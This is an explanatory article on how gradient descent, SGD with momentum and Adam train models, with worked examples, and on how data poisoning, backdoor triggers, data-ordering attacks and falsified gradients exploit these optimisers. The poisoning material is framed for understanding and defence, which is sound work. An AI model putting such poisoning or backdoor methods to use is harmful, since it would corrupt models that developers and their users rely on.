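# Gradient descent, SGD and Adam as training optimisers, and how poisoning attacks exploit them

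## How gradient descent trains a model, and what it means to poison it

Gradient descent finds a low point of a function by taking repeated steps downhill. Augustin-Louis Cauchy suggested it in 1847, and developers now train almost all neural networks with some variant of it. The two most common variants, according to *Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022), are stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples, and Adam, which also adapts the step size for each parameter. Both compute every step from training data, and much of that data comes from people the developer has never met. Data poisoning means deliberately corrupting training data to change what the trained model does.

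### From examples to a gradient

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers. It turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the object shown. The adjustable numbers are called parameters, or weights, and θ stands for all of them. Large neural networks have billions of parameters, but a model with one parameter is enough to show how training works.

Suppose a model predicts the price of a taxi ride as θ times its length in kilometres. The training data contain two 1 km rides that cost €2 each and two 3 km rides that cost €6 each. The loss, L(θ), measures how wrong the model is on these data. Here it is half the squared error, averaged over the four rides. At θ = 0 the model predicts that every ride is free, and the loss is 10. At θ = 2 every prediction is right and the loss is zero.

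The gradient, ∇L(θ), is the vector of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. For a ride of length x and price y, the slope is x(θx − y). At θ = 0, this is −2 for each short ride and −18 for each long one, an average of −10. The average is negative, so raising θ slightly lowers the loss.

Gradient descent moves the parameters against the gradient:

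θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

The factor η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. With η = 0.1, the taxi model goes from θ = 0 to 1, then to 1.5, then to 1.75, halving its distance from the right answer each time. Weissmann (2026), in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*, shows that of all directions of equal length, the one opposite to the gradient has the steepest downward slope, which is why the update has a minus sign. This holds only at the current point, because the gradient carries no information about points further away.

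For a network with many layers, a program finds the gradient by backpropagation. A forward pass computes the loss and stores every intermediate value, then a backward pass applies the chain rule of calculus from the loss back to each parameter. One backward pass yields the slopes for all the parameters and, according to *A Unified Perspective on Optimization in Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2025), takes an amount of computation roughly proportional to that of the forward pass. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) attributes the universal use of backpropagation to the fact that training involves very many parameters but only a single loss.

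### How large a step can be

The simplest loss with a minimum is L(θ) = ½aθ², a parabola with its lowest point at zero. The number a is its curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. The gradient is aθ, so the update becomes

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − ηaθ(t) = (1 − ηa)θ(t)

Each step multiplies θ by 1 − ηa. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the effect with a curvature of 20 and learning rates of 0.09 and 0.11. The table starts from θ = 1, where the loss is 10, and adds three more learning rates.

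| Learning rate η | Factor 1 − 20η | θ at steps 0 to 4 | Loss at step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.6 | 1, 0.6, 0.36, 0.216, 0.130 | 0.17 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0.09 | −0.8 | 1, −0.8, 0.64, −0.512, 0.410 | 1.68 |
| 0.10 | −1 | 1, −1, 1, −1, 1 | 10 |
| 0.11 | −1.2 | 1, −1.2, 1.44, −1.728, 2.074 | 43.0 |

At a learning rate of 0.02, the parameter moves steadily towards zero. At 0.09 it overshoots the minimum on every step but lands a little closer each time, so it still converges. At 0.10 it jumps back and forth for ever without getting any closer. At 0.11 each overshoot is larger than the last, and training diverges.

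The distance from the minimum shrinks only if the factor 1 − ηa lies strictly between −1 and 1. It is below 1 when η is positive, and above −1 when ηa < 2. Gradient descent on this loss therefore converges exactly when 0 < η < 2/a. For a curvature of 20, that is any positive rate below 0.1.

With more than one parameter, the curvature differs from one direction to another. On a quadratic loss, each principal direction behaves like a separate parabola, and the steepest one sets the limit on the learning rate. In the example of Cohen and colleagues, the second direction has a curvature of 1. At η = 0.11, that direction converges, with its error multiplied by 0.89 at each step, but the steep direction diverges, so the whole run fails. At η = 0.09, both converge, but the shallow direction needs about 49 steps to shrink its error a hundredfold, while the steep one needs about 21. A developer who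 wants faster progress in the shallow directions therefore has a reason to raise the learning rate towards the limit set by the steepest one.

### Convex losses and neural networks

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (Garrigos and Gower, 2023) gives this definition in symbols. The taxi model's loss is convex, and a convex loss cannot have a second, shallower valley where training might get stuck.

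For such losses, if a minimum exists and the curvature never exceeds some number ℓ, any fixed learning rate below 2/ℓ brings the loss down to its minimum. Weissmann shows that the remaining gap after k steps is at most a constant divided by k, where the constant grows as the rate approaches 2/ℓ. Garrigos and Gower express the same result as the number of steps needed to come within ε of the lowest loss, which is proportional to D²ℓ/ε, where D is the distance from the starting point to the minimum. Making ε ten times smaller therefore takes ten times as many steps. Convergence is much faster if the curvature also stays above some positive number μ. The error then shrinks by a constant factor per step, at best (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), where κ is the ratio ℓ/μ. For ℓ = 20 and μ = 1, that factor is 19/21, or about 0.905, at a learning rate of about 0.095.

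Neural network losses are not convex, so gradient descent has much weaker guarantees on them. With a learning rate below 2/ℓ, any point where gradient descent settles has zero gradient. That point may be the lowest point, a poor local minimum, or a saddle, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. Weissmann cites a result that training from a random start almost never ends at a typical saddle if the steps are small enough, but the result does not bound how long escaping a saddle takes. No general theorem guarantees that the final loss will be near the lowest possible one.

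In practice, η may also fail to stay below the limit. Cohen and colleagues trained networks on the gradient of the whole training set (full-batch gradient descent) and tracked the sharpness, which is the curvature in the steepest direction. The sharpness rose to 2/η, which is 200 for a rate of 0.01, and then hovered there, while the loss jumped up and down in the short run but fell in the long run. They called this the edge of stability. On a parabola such training would diverge. Damian and colleagues explained that real training does not, because the loss also has a cubic term. Through this term, an oscillation of size x in the steep direction adds to each update a step of size ½ηx² down the gradient of the sharpness. Growing oscillations therefore reduce the sharpness until it falls below 2/η, and then they die away. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen,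 Damian and colleagues, 2024) averaged out the oscillations to obtain a smooth path, the central flow, which closely predicts the long-run course of real networks, but it left open why sharpness rises in the first place. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (Litman, 2026) argues that the earlier accounts are only local and derives an identity for the whole run: the shortfalls of curvature below 2/η, weighted by squared step length, add up to twice the total fall in the loss. That fall is finite, so if the steps keep accumulating, training must visit curvatures close to 2/η. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Berthier, 2026) derives the central flow as a limiting case, but only formally, without a rigorous proof. In experiments on three architectures, *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) found that smooth models which settle at the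 threshold track the real steps orders of magnitude more closely than one which does not. These results are for full-batch training; under SGD, sharpness does not level off at a fixed value.

### How data reach the update

The training data enter the update rule through the gradient, which is an average over the n training examples:

∇L(θ) = (1/n) [∇L₁(θ) + ∇L₂(θ) + … + ∇Lₙ(θ)]

Anyone who supplies some of the training examples supplies some of the terms in this sum. In the taxi data, suppose someone records one of the 3 km rides as free. Its slope at θ = 0 changes from −18 to 0, the average changes from −10 to −5.5, and the first update moves θ to 0.55 instead of 1. The minimum of the loss moves from 2 to 1.1, and gradient descent converges to it with no sign that the data is wrong. Recording a 1 km ride as free instead would have moved the minimum only to 1.9. An attacker's influence therefore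 depends on both the number of false examples and the size of the gradient each one produces.

Even a correct example can disrupt training. Adding a fifth ride of 10 km at its correct price of €20 leaves the best value of θ at 2, but it raises the curvature from 5 to 24. The curvature for this model is the average squared length of the rides, and its increase lowers the limit on the learning rate from 0.4 to about 0.083. At η = 0.1, θ now goes from 0 to 4.8, −1.92 and then 7.49, and training diverges. Developers routinely rescale their inputs to a common range, which would stop an attack this crude.

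### The vocabulary of attacks

Poisoning attacks predate today's neural networks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), dates the first cases to 2006, against a system that generated signatures of computer worms, and to 2008, against spam filters. It distinguishes data poisoning, in which the attacker inserts or modifies training examples, from model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the model's parameters, for instance by sending false updates.

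Attackers also differ in what they want. In an availability attack, the attacker tries to make the whole model useless or its training much slower, as with the 10 km ride. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to change the output only on particular inputs, perhaps a single photograph. The model works normally on everything else, so an ordinary accuracy test is unlikely to expose the attack.

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a signal chosen by the attacker. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a vision system that fails to detect anyone whose shirt carries a certain symbol. The attacker has to plant examples in the training data and later present the trigger to the finished model. A low training loss is no evidence against a backdoor, because the poisoned examples are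 part of the training set and a model that fits them well has learned the behaviour the attacker wanted.

A clean-label poison is a poisoned example whose label still looks correct to a human. For example, the attacker leaves the label "cat" on a picture of a cat and changes the pixels slightly. Vassilev and colleagues instead call an attack clean-label if the attacker cannot choose the labels. An attack can meet this second definition but not the first, because the attacker may still distort a picture so badly that any inspector would discard it. Schwarzschild and colleagues found such distortion in published attacks that passed as clean-label, one of which turned a cat into an unrecognisable image.

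Researchers usually measure poisoning by the attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the attacker's chosen behaviour occurs. This rate depends on the training set-up as well as the attack. When Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced one backdoor attack under its original conditions, it succeeded 69% of the time. On ResNet-18, a more widely used image network, the rate fell to as low as 18%.

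### What an attacker may control

An attacker can influence the update through four things: the examples, their order, the random numbers used in training, and the gradients that participants report.

The training examples are usually the easiest for an attacker to reach, because developers collect them from the open web or from their own users. Schwarzschild and colleagues say that properly vetting data is often infeasible at the scale of collections such as one of about 9 million images and another of about 233 million product items. They also cite a survey in which 28 organisations feared poisoning more than other attacks on machine learning.

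The order of the data matters because training normally updates θ after every batch, before it has used all the data. For example, a model could train on the four taxi rides one at a time at η = 0.1, with one of the long rides falsely recorded as free. If the false ride comes first, followed by the two short rides and the correctly recorded long one, θ ends the pass at 1.84. Moving the false ride to the end, without changing any of the data, makes θ end at 0.18 instead.

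Random numbers typically determine a model's starting parameters and the order of its training examples. An attacker who can predict or choose these numbers gains some control over both without changing any examples. Vassilev and colleagues list the random number generator among the parts of the source code that an attacker might modify, along with third-party libraries, which are often open source.

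When several parties train one model together, an attacker can tamper with the gradients that are reported. In federated learning, for example, each participant computes an update on its own data and sends it to a server, which combines the updates. A dishonest participant can send any vector, including one that no real training example would produce. Researchers call this a gradient attack or a Byzantine attack.

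## Stochastic gradient descent and momentum

Full-batch gradient descent has to compute a gradient for every training example before it can take a single step. With a million examples, one update costs a million forward and backward passes, and training may need thousands of updates. SGD instead draws a small random batch of B examples, averages their gradients and takes the step at once:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − ηg(t), where g(t) is the average of ∇Lᵢ(θ(t)) over the B examples in the batch

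*Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016), a review of the field, explains how SGD saves computation using the example of a training set that consists of ten copies of a smaller one. The full gradient is the same for both sets but takes ten times as much computation on the larger one, while an SGD step takes the same amount on either. Real data sets seldom contain exact copies, but many contain a lot of near-duplicates.

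The review also compares the total work on convex losses whose curvature stays above some positive number. To come within ε of the lowest loss, full-batch gradient descent needs work proportional to n log(1/ε), while SGD needs work proportional to 1/ε, regardless of n. Leaving out constants, with a million examples and an ε of 0.001, the full-batch method computes about 6.9 million gradients and SGD computes 1,000. At an ε of 10⁻⁸, the full-batch method needs fewer, about 18 million compared with 100 million for SGD. Such precision is rarely useful, because the training set is only a sample, and even a perfect fit to it leaves an error on new data.

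One of the review's experiments compared SGD with a full-batch method that also estimates curvature, on a text classification task. SGD was far ahead over the first ten epochs (passes through the training set). It made most of its progress in the first one or two, then slowed drastically, and the full-batch method would eventually have overtaken it. The experimenters also had to run SGD several times to find a good learning rate.

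### Right on average, but noisy

If SGD draws an example uniformly at random, each of the n examples has probability 1/n. The expected gradient of one draw is therefore

(1/n)∇L₁(θ) + (1/n)∇L₂(θ) + … + (1/n)∇Lₙ(θ) = ∇L(θ)

which is the full gradient. A batch averages B such draws, so its expected gradient is the same. Statisticians call an estimate with this property unbiased.

A single batch can still give a slope far from the average. In the taxi data at θ = 0, the average slope is −10, but one random ride gives either −2 or −18, with a variance of 64. The average of two independent draws is −2 a quarter of the time, −10 half the time and −18 a quarter of the time, which gives a variance of 32. For a batch of B independent draws, the variance is 64/B. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so making a batch a hundred times larger reduces the error only tenfold.

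Larger batches therefore don't automatically reduce the computation needed. According to *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*, single-example SGD reaches about the same error as SGD with batches of B examples, for about the same total computation, if its learning rate is B times smaller. Batches help in practice because a graphics processor can handle many examples in parallel.

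Unbiased gradient estimates do not protect against poisoned data. If one of the long rides is falsely recorded as free, a random draw has an expected slope of −5.5, which is the exact gradient of the corrupted loss. Random sampling makes the poison's influence vary from step to step, but its average strength is the same as in full-batch training.

### Why SGD hovers around a minimum

In the original taxi data, the slope of every ride is zero at θ = 2, so the noise vanishes exactly where training should stop. This is unusual, because real examples are best fitted by different values of θ. Suppose the data contain two rides of 1 km, one costing €1 and the other €3. The loss is lowest at θ = 2, and the slope is θ − 1 for the €1 ride and θ − 3 for the €3 ride. Every step raises θ when it is below 1 and lowers it when it is above 3. Between 1 and 3, the €1 ride lowers θ and the €3 ride raises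 it. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* calls such an interval a "region of confusion".

At θ = 2 the full gradient is zero, so full-batch gradient descent stays there. SGD draws a slope of either 1 or −1 and moves away by η. If e = θ − 2 is the error, each step changes it to (1 − η)e + η or (1 − η)e − η with equal probability. The factor 1 − η shrinks the old error while the ±η term adds new error, and the two effects balance when the variance of e equals η/(2 − η).

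| Learning rate η | Steps to halve the expected distance | Typical distance from the minimum in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.58 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 0.23 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 0.07 |

A lower learning rate keeps SGD closer to the minimum but takes much longer to get there. Developers therefore use a learning-rate schedule, which starts with a high rate and lowers it during training. One schedule in the review keeps the rate η fixed until the loss stops improving, then halves it and repeats. Each halving of the rate halves the excess loss but needs twice as many steps as the one before, so the excess loss falls roughly as one over the number of steps.

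For the non-convex losses of neural networks, the guarantee again covers only the size of the gradient. At a fixed learning rate η, the average squared gradient falls to a floor proportional to η and to the noise.

### The Robbins–Monro conditions

SGD comes from a statistical method for experiments. *A Stochastic Approximation Method* (Robbins and Monro, 1951) gives a rule for finding the level x at which the average response to an experiment equals a target α, when each measurement y is noisy. One application was bioassay, where the experimenter may learn only whether a subject responded to a chosen dose. The rule moves x by a(α − y) after each measurement, where a is a positive number that changes from step to step. If the response is the gradient of a loss and the target is zero, this is SGD with learning rate a. Robbins and Monro also suggested averaging a group of measurements before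 each move, an early form of the batch.

They proved that x converges to the right level if the average response rises with x and the rates satisfy two conditions, given here in their usual modern form:

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … = ∞

η₁² + η₂² + η₃² + … < ∞

The learning rates must sum to infinity so that the parameters can move any distance needed to reach the minimum. If the rate halves at every step, from ½ to ¼ to ⅛ and so on, the rates add up to only 1. In the example with the two fares, the expected distance from the minimum is then multiplied by ½, ¾, ⅞ and so on. The product of these factors is about 0.29, so about 29% of the starting distance remains however long training lasts.

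Requiring the squared learning rates to have a finite sum limits the noise. A step at rate η adds a random error with variance proportional to η², so the total variance added over the run is finite, and the steady pull towards the minimum can remove it. A constant rate breaks this condition, which is why SGD then keeps fluctuating around the minimum.

The rates 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on satisfy both conditions because their sum grows without limit, while their squares add up to π²/6, or about 1.64. With the two fares, this schedule makes θ the average of all the fares drawn so far. The typical error in θ is 0.1 after 100 draws and 0.01 after 10,000.

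The conditions guarantee convergence, but it can be very slow. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* cites a problem with one parameter and no noise, where a schedule of this type started from too low a learning rate. After a billion steps, the parameter was still more than 0.01 from the minimum.

### Shuffling in place of independent draws

The classical theory assumes that SGD samples with replacement, meaning that it draws each example from the whole training set, including examples it has already drawn. In n draws from a large set of n examples, some examples come up more than once and others not at all. Any given example has about a 37% chance of being left out.

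Training software usually shuffles the data at the start of each epoch, then uses every example exactly once during that epoch. Liu (2026), in *Random Reshuffling for Smooth Convex Optimization*, distinguishes this random reshuffling from the simpler practices of shuffling only once before training and not shuffling at all.

Reshuffling makes the draws within an epoch dependent, which usually helps. In the two-fare example, each epoch uses both rides once, so their errors nearly cancel. At η = 0.1, independent draws leave θ a typical distance of 0.23 from the minimum, while reshuffling reduces the typical distance at the end of an epoch to 0.017. Some error remains because the later ride has slightly more influence. If the €3 ride comes last in every epoch, θ ends each epoch near 2.05, and if the €1 ride always comes last, near 1.95. The shuffle has to be random for this effect to average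 out.

*Shuffling the Data, Stretching the Step-size* (2026) describes one reshuffled epoch as roughly equal to one full-gradient step at n times the learning rate. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) gives the error after T steps as proportional to 1/T for sampling with replacement and to n/T² for reshuffling. Ignoring constants, reshuffling has the smaller error once T exceeds n, which happens after the first epoch.

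Until recently, proofs of this advantage on smooth convex losses required a learning rate below about 1/(nℓ), where n is the number of examples and ℓ is the largest curvature of any single example's loss. For a data set of a million examples, that is far lower than any rate developers use. Liu proved that, at any fixed rate η below 2/ℓ and after any number of epochs, the guarantee for reshuffling is at least as good as the one for independent draws. The part of the guarantee that comes from noise is multiplied by ηnℓ when that number is below 1, and otherwise stays the same. At ordinary rates on large data sets, ηnℓ is above 1, so the theorem shows only that reshuffling does no harm.

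### Momentum

SGD with momentum moves the parameters by a running accumulation of past gradients instead of the latest gradient alone. Boris Polyak introduced the method in 1964. Sutskever, Martens and colleagues (2013), in *On the importance of initialization and momentum in deep learning*, write it as two updates:

v(t+1) = μv(t) − ηg(t)

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + v(t+1)

The vector v is the velocity, which normally starts at zero. The momentum coefficient μ lies between 0 and 1, and 0.9 is a common choice. At μ = 0 the rule reduces to plain SGD.

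If the gradient stays at g, the velocity grows from −ηg to −1.9ηg to −2.71ηg and approaches −10ηg. If the gradient switches between g and −g at every step, successive contributions largely cancel, and the size of the velocity settles at about 0.53ηg. Momentum thus speeds up progress along shallow directions, where the gradient changes little, and damps the jumps across steep ones. Polyak showed that momentum can cut the number of steps near a minimum by a factor of about √κ, where κ is the ratio of the steepest curvature to the shallowest. For the earlier example with curvatures of 20 and 1, the factor is about 4.5.

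Polyak's result assumes exact gradients, and researchers disagree about how much momentum helps with noisy ones. Sutskever and colleagues trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, for 750,000 updates with batches of 200. On images of faces, the best run with this form of momentum reduced the squared error to 8.3, compared with 36.4 for plain SGD. However, the highest learning rate they tried was 0.05, which kept plain SGD from taking steps as large as those that momentum builds up, and this limit may explain part of the gap.

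*The Marginal Value of Momentum for Small Learning Rate SGD* (Wang, Malladi and colleagues, 2023) proved that at small learning rates, SGD with momentum behaves much like plain SGD with a learning rate of η/(1 − μ). In the paper's experiments, momentum helped little in fine-tuning a language model or in training image classifiers with small and medium batches. It did help with large batches, which allow high learning rates. *When and Why Momentum Accelerates SGD* (2023) likewise found that momentum helped only when η/(1 − μ) exceeded a threshold.

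Momentum also makes the parameters' path look smoother than it is. Wang and colleagues compared SGD with and without momentum at the same value of η/(1 − μ), with a constant true gradient and random noise. At μ = 0.9, the variance of each update was 19 times smaller with momentum. But each random error carried over into later updates, so over a long run the parameters ended up almost as widely scattered as under plain SGD.

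### How long one gradient persists

A gradient g that enters the velocity at some step contributes −ηg to that update. The next update multiplies the velocity by μ, so the same gradient contributes −μηg, then −μ²ηg, and so on. Its total contribution is

−ηg(1 + μ + μ² + μ³ + …) = −ηg/(1 − μ)

At μ = 0.9 this is −10ηg, ten times the plain SGD step. After k updates, a fraction μᵏ of the total remains to be applied.

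| Updates so far | Movement so far, in units of ηg | Share still to come |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 90% |
| 3 | 2.71 | 73% |
| 7 | 5.22 | 48% |
| 22 | 9.02 | 10% |
| 44 | 9.90 | 1% |

About half the effect therefore remains after seven updates. At μ = 0.99 the total is 100 times the plain step, and half of it remains after about 69 updates. These figures count only the direct effect of g. Once the parameters have moved, later gradients also change, and on a convex loss they tend to push the parameters back.

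The same arithmetic applies to a poisoned gradient. Momentum delays its effect but does not increase its share of the total movement, because momentum multiplies clean gradients by the same factor. If a developer discovers a poisoned batch seven updates later and deletes it from the data, nearly half of its direct effect is still stored in the velocity. A developer who restores the parameters from before the batch therefore also needs to restore or clear the velocity. Some defences against false gradients rely on momentum to average out the noise in clean gradients.

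If the learning rate η changes in the meantime, the result depends on how the software implements momentum. The rule of Sutskever and colleagues multiplies each gradient by η before storing it, so an old gradient keeps its old rate. PyTorch, a widely used library, stores the gradients without η and multiplies the whole velocity by the current rate. Suppose a schedule cuts the rate tenfold seven updates after a poisoned gradient g arrives. Under the rule of Sutskever and colleagues, the gradient still moves the parameters by 10ηg in total, where η is the original rate. In PyTorch, the total is about 5.7ηg.

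### The assumption that attackers exploit

The unbiasedness of the batch gradient and Robbins and Monro's convergence proof both assume that batches are random samples of genuine data. An attacker can break this assumption by falsifying examples, so that SGD follows an unbiased estimate of the wrong gradient. An attacker can also leave the examples intact and interfere with the sampling, for instance by reordering the batches so that successive errors reinforce each other instead of cancelling. The update rule receives only the averaged gradient, so it cannot detect either change. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2021) points out that SGD assumes uniform random sampling, but that in practice "this randomness is rarely tested or enforced".

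## How Adam scales each parameter's step

SGD uses one learning rate for all parameters, so the steepest direction limits that rate and slows progress in the shallow ones. *Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014) gives each parameter its own step size, which depends on how large its recent gradients have been. The name is short for "adaptive moment estimation".

Adam builds on two earlier methods, AdaGrad and RMSProp. AdaGrad divides each parameter's gradient by the square root of the sum of its past squared gradients, so the steps keep shrinking as the sum grows. RMSProp replaces the sum with a running average, so older gradients count for less over time. Adam adds momentum to RMSProp, along with a correction for the first steps.

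### The update line by line

Adam stores two numbers for each parameter, m and v, which both start at zero. If g(t) is the parameter's slope on the batch at step t, the update is

m(t) = β₁m(t−1) + (1 − β₁)g(t)

v(t) = β₂v(t−1) + (1 − β₂)g(t)²

m̂(t) = m(t)/(1 − β₁ᵗ)

v̂(t) = v(t)/(1 − β₂ᵗ)

θ(t) = θ(t−1) − ηm̂(t)/(√v̂(t) + ε)

Kingma and Ba recommend η = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸.

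The first line is a form of momentum. The factor 1 − β₁ makes m an average of past gradients rather than a sum, so if the gradient stays at g, m approaches g. The second line averages the squared gradients in the same way but over a much longer period. At the recommended settings, a gradient's weight halves after about seven steps in m and about 700 in v.

The third and fourth lines correct for m and v starting at zero. After one step, m is only 0.1g and v is only 0.001g². Dividing m by 1 − 0.9 and v by 1 − 0.999 restores them to g and g². Without this correction, a parameter with a constant gradient would move by 3.2η on its first step, and its steps would grow to 6.6η by the twelfth. The correction fades as t grows, because β₁ᵗ and β₂ᵗ approach zero.

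The last line divides the average gradient by the typical size of recent gradients. The constant ε prevents division by zero and shrinks the step when gradients are extremely small. A parameter whose gradient stays at 10⁻⁸ moves by only η/2 per step, because ε doubles the denominator.

### Gradients of 10 and 0.1

The table shows Adam's first step at the recommended settings for two parameters whose gradients stay constant, one at 10 and the other at 0.1.

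| Quantity | Gradient 10 | Gradient 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| m | 1 | 0.01 |
| v | 0.1 | 0.00001 |
| m̂ | 10 | 0.1 |
| v̂ | 100 | 0.01 |
| m̂/√v̂ | 1 | 1 |
| Adam's step | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| SGD's step at the same η | −0.01 | −0.0001 |

At the second step, the steeper parameter's m rises to 1.9 and its v to 0.1999. The corrections divide these by 0.19 and 0.001999, which gives 10 and 100 again, so the step is the same size. After 1,000 steps, Adam has moved both parameters by −1, while SGD has moved the steeper one by −10 and the other by −0.1.

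For a constant gradient, m̂/√v̂ is g/|g|, the sign of g. If β₁, β₂ and ε were all zero, this would hold for any gradient, and Adam would move every parameter by exactly η against the sign of its latest gradient. The averages shrink the steps when the sign keeps changing. If the gradient alternates between 1 and −1, a pure sign rule keeps taking full steps back and forth. Under Adam, the positive and negative gradients nearly cancel in m but not in v, so the steps shrink to about 0.05η. Kingma and Ba call m̂/√v̂ a signal-to-noise ratio because it is close to 1 in size when the gradients are consistent and close to 0 when they mostly cancel.

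Multiplying every gradient by 100 multiplies both m̂ and √v̂ by 100, so the steps stay the same. A training example with a large gradient still outweighs the others in its batch, because Adam scales the gradient only after it has been averaged over the batch. The scaling evens out step sizes across parameters, and it also makes each step depend on how large the parameter's latest gradients are relative to its earlier ones.

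Because v decays slowly, a single outlier gradient can shrink a parameter's steps long afterwards. Suppose a parameter has had a steady gradient of 1 and then receives a single gradient of 100. SGD takes a step of 100η. Adam's step is only 3.3η, and the outlier contributes about 30η in total as it fades from m. But the outlier's square raises v from 1 to 11, and 700 steps later an ordinary gradient still moves the parameter by only about 0.4η. The parameter eventually loses about 1,500η of progress, far more than the 30η the outlier contributed. At β₂ = 0.95, v decays much faster and the loss is about 100η. Many developers limit such outliers by clipping, which shrinks any gradient whose length exceeds a set limit.

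### Rare gradients

Suppose one parameter receives a gradient of 1 at every step, while another receives a gradient of 1 once in 1,000 steps and zero otherwise. Over 1,000 steps, SGD moves the first parameter by 1,000η and the second by η.

Under Adam with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the first parameter also moves by 1,000η. For the second, each rare gradient adds 0.001 to v, and about 37% of the earlier value remains when the next one arrives. The value of v just after each gradient therefore settles at 0.001/(1 − 0.37), or about 0.0016, and its square root is about 0.04. Since m is then 0.1, the parameter moves by 0.1η/0.04, or 2.5η. √v hardly changes over the steps that follow, so, as with ordinary momentum, the total movement is about ten times this first step, or 25η. The first parameter now moves about 40 times as far as the second.

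The same calculation works for other intervals, and for β₂ = 0.95, a common setting for language models.

| Steps between rare gradients | SGD | Adam, β₂ = 0.999 | Adam, β₂ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 to 1 | 3.2 to 1 | 3.2 to 1 |
| 100 | 100 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 17 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 to 1 | 40 to 1 | 171 to 1 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 to 1 | 315 to 1 | 1,713 to 1 |

As long as several of the rare gradients still contribute noticeably to v, Adam reduces a ratio of n to 1 to roughly √n to 1. For rarer gradients the benefit levels off, and Adam amplifies them relative to SGD by at most about 32 times at β₂ = 0.999 and about 6 times at β₂ = 0.95. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) reports that BERT used 0.999, while GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 used 0.95.

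At the recommended settings, Adam's steps can exceed 3.2η, the maximum that Kingma and Ba give. A parameter takes a step of that size when it receives a nonzero gradient after a long run of zeros. If it keeps receiving the same gradient, its steps grow to 6.6η by the twelfth, as they would at the start of training without bias correction.

Adam amplifies rare signals to a parameter whose gradients are usually small, whether they come from an unusual word in clean text or from a planted trigger. If other examples also send ordinary gradients to that parameter, they keep v high and most of the amplification disappears. Only experiments can therefore show whether Adam makes poisoning easier.

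### Weight decay and AdamW

Developers often try to keep parameters small, which tends to improve a model's results on new data. L2 regularisation does this by adding a penalty of ½λθ² to the loss for each parameter. The penalty's slope is λθ, so SGD subtracts an extra ηλθ at every step. Weight decay leaves the loss unchanged and shrinks each parameter by a fixed fraction at every step. Under SGD the two methods give the same result.

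Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, showed that L2 regularisation and weight decay differ under Adam, because Adam divides the L2 penalty's gradient by √v̂ along with the rest of the gradient. Take two parameters that both equal 1, with gradients that fluctuate around zero with typical sizes of 10 and 0.1. With λ = 0.01, the penalty adds 0.01 to each gradient. After the division, it pulls the first parameter towards zero by about 0.001η per step and the second by about 0.1η, so the parameter with the larger gradients gets a hundred times less regularisation.

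AdamW, their modified version, applies the decay outside the division:

θ(t) = θ(t−1) − ηm̂(t)/(√v̂(t) + ε) − ηλθ(t−1)

Both parameters now shrink by the same fraction. In this common form, the decay is proportional to η. Loshchilov and Hutter's version scales the decay by the learning-rate schedule but not by the base learning rate, so a developer can tune the base learning rate and the decay strength more independently.

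"Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization" compared AdamW with Adam using an L2 penalty by training an image classifier for 100 epochs, and AdamW did better under all three kinds of learning-rate schedule tested. Across two image data sets and training runs of up to 1,800 epochs, AdamW had a relative test error about 15% lower. Part of Adam's earlier disadvantage against SGD on images therefore came from how software implemented regularisation.

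### A simple problem on which Adam fails

Kingma and Ba also published a proof that Adam converges on convex losses. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019) identifies an error in the proof and gives a counterexample with one parameter, confined to the range from −1 to 1. The slope of the loss is C, a number greater than 2, at every third step and −1 at all other steps. The average slope is positive, so the best value is −1. With β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 1/(1 + C²), Adam goes to +1, the worst value in the range.

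For C = 3, β₂ is 0.1. Once v has settled into its cycle, three steps look like this, with movements in units of η:

| Slope | √v | Adam | SGD | AMSGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.86 | −1.05 | −3 | −1.05 |
| −1 | 1.31 | +0.76 | +1 | +0.35 |
| −1 | 1.04 | +0.97 | +1 | +0.35 |
| Total | | +0.68 | −1 | −0.35 |

Adam adds the large slope to v before dividing by √v, which cuts that slope's step from 3η to about η. By the time the small slopes arrive, v has fallen, so they get almost full steps. In this example Adam nearly just counts the slopes' signs, and two of the three signs point the wrong way.

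The last column shows AMSGrad, the repair by Reddi and colleagues, which divides by the square root of the largest v so far. Its denominator never falls, so the small slopes cannot be scaled back up. The original proof rested on the false assumption that Adam's denominator could not fall fast enough to raise the effective learning rate.

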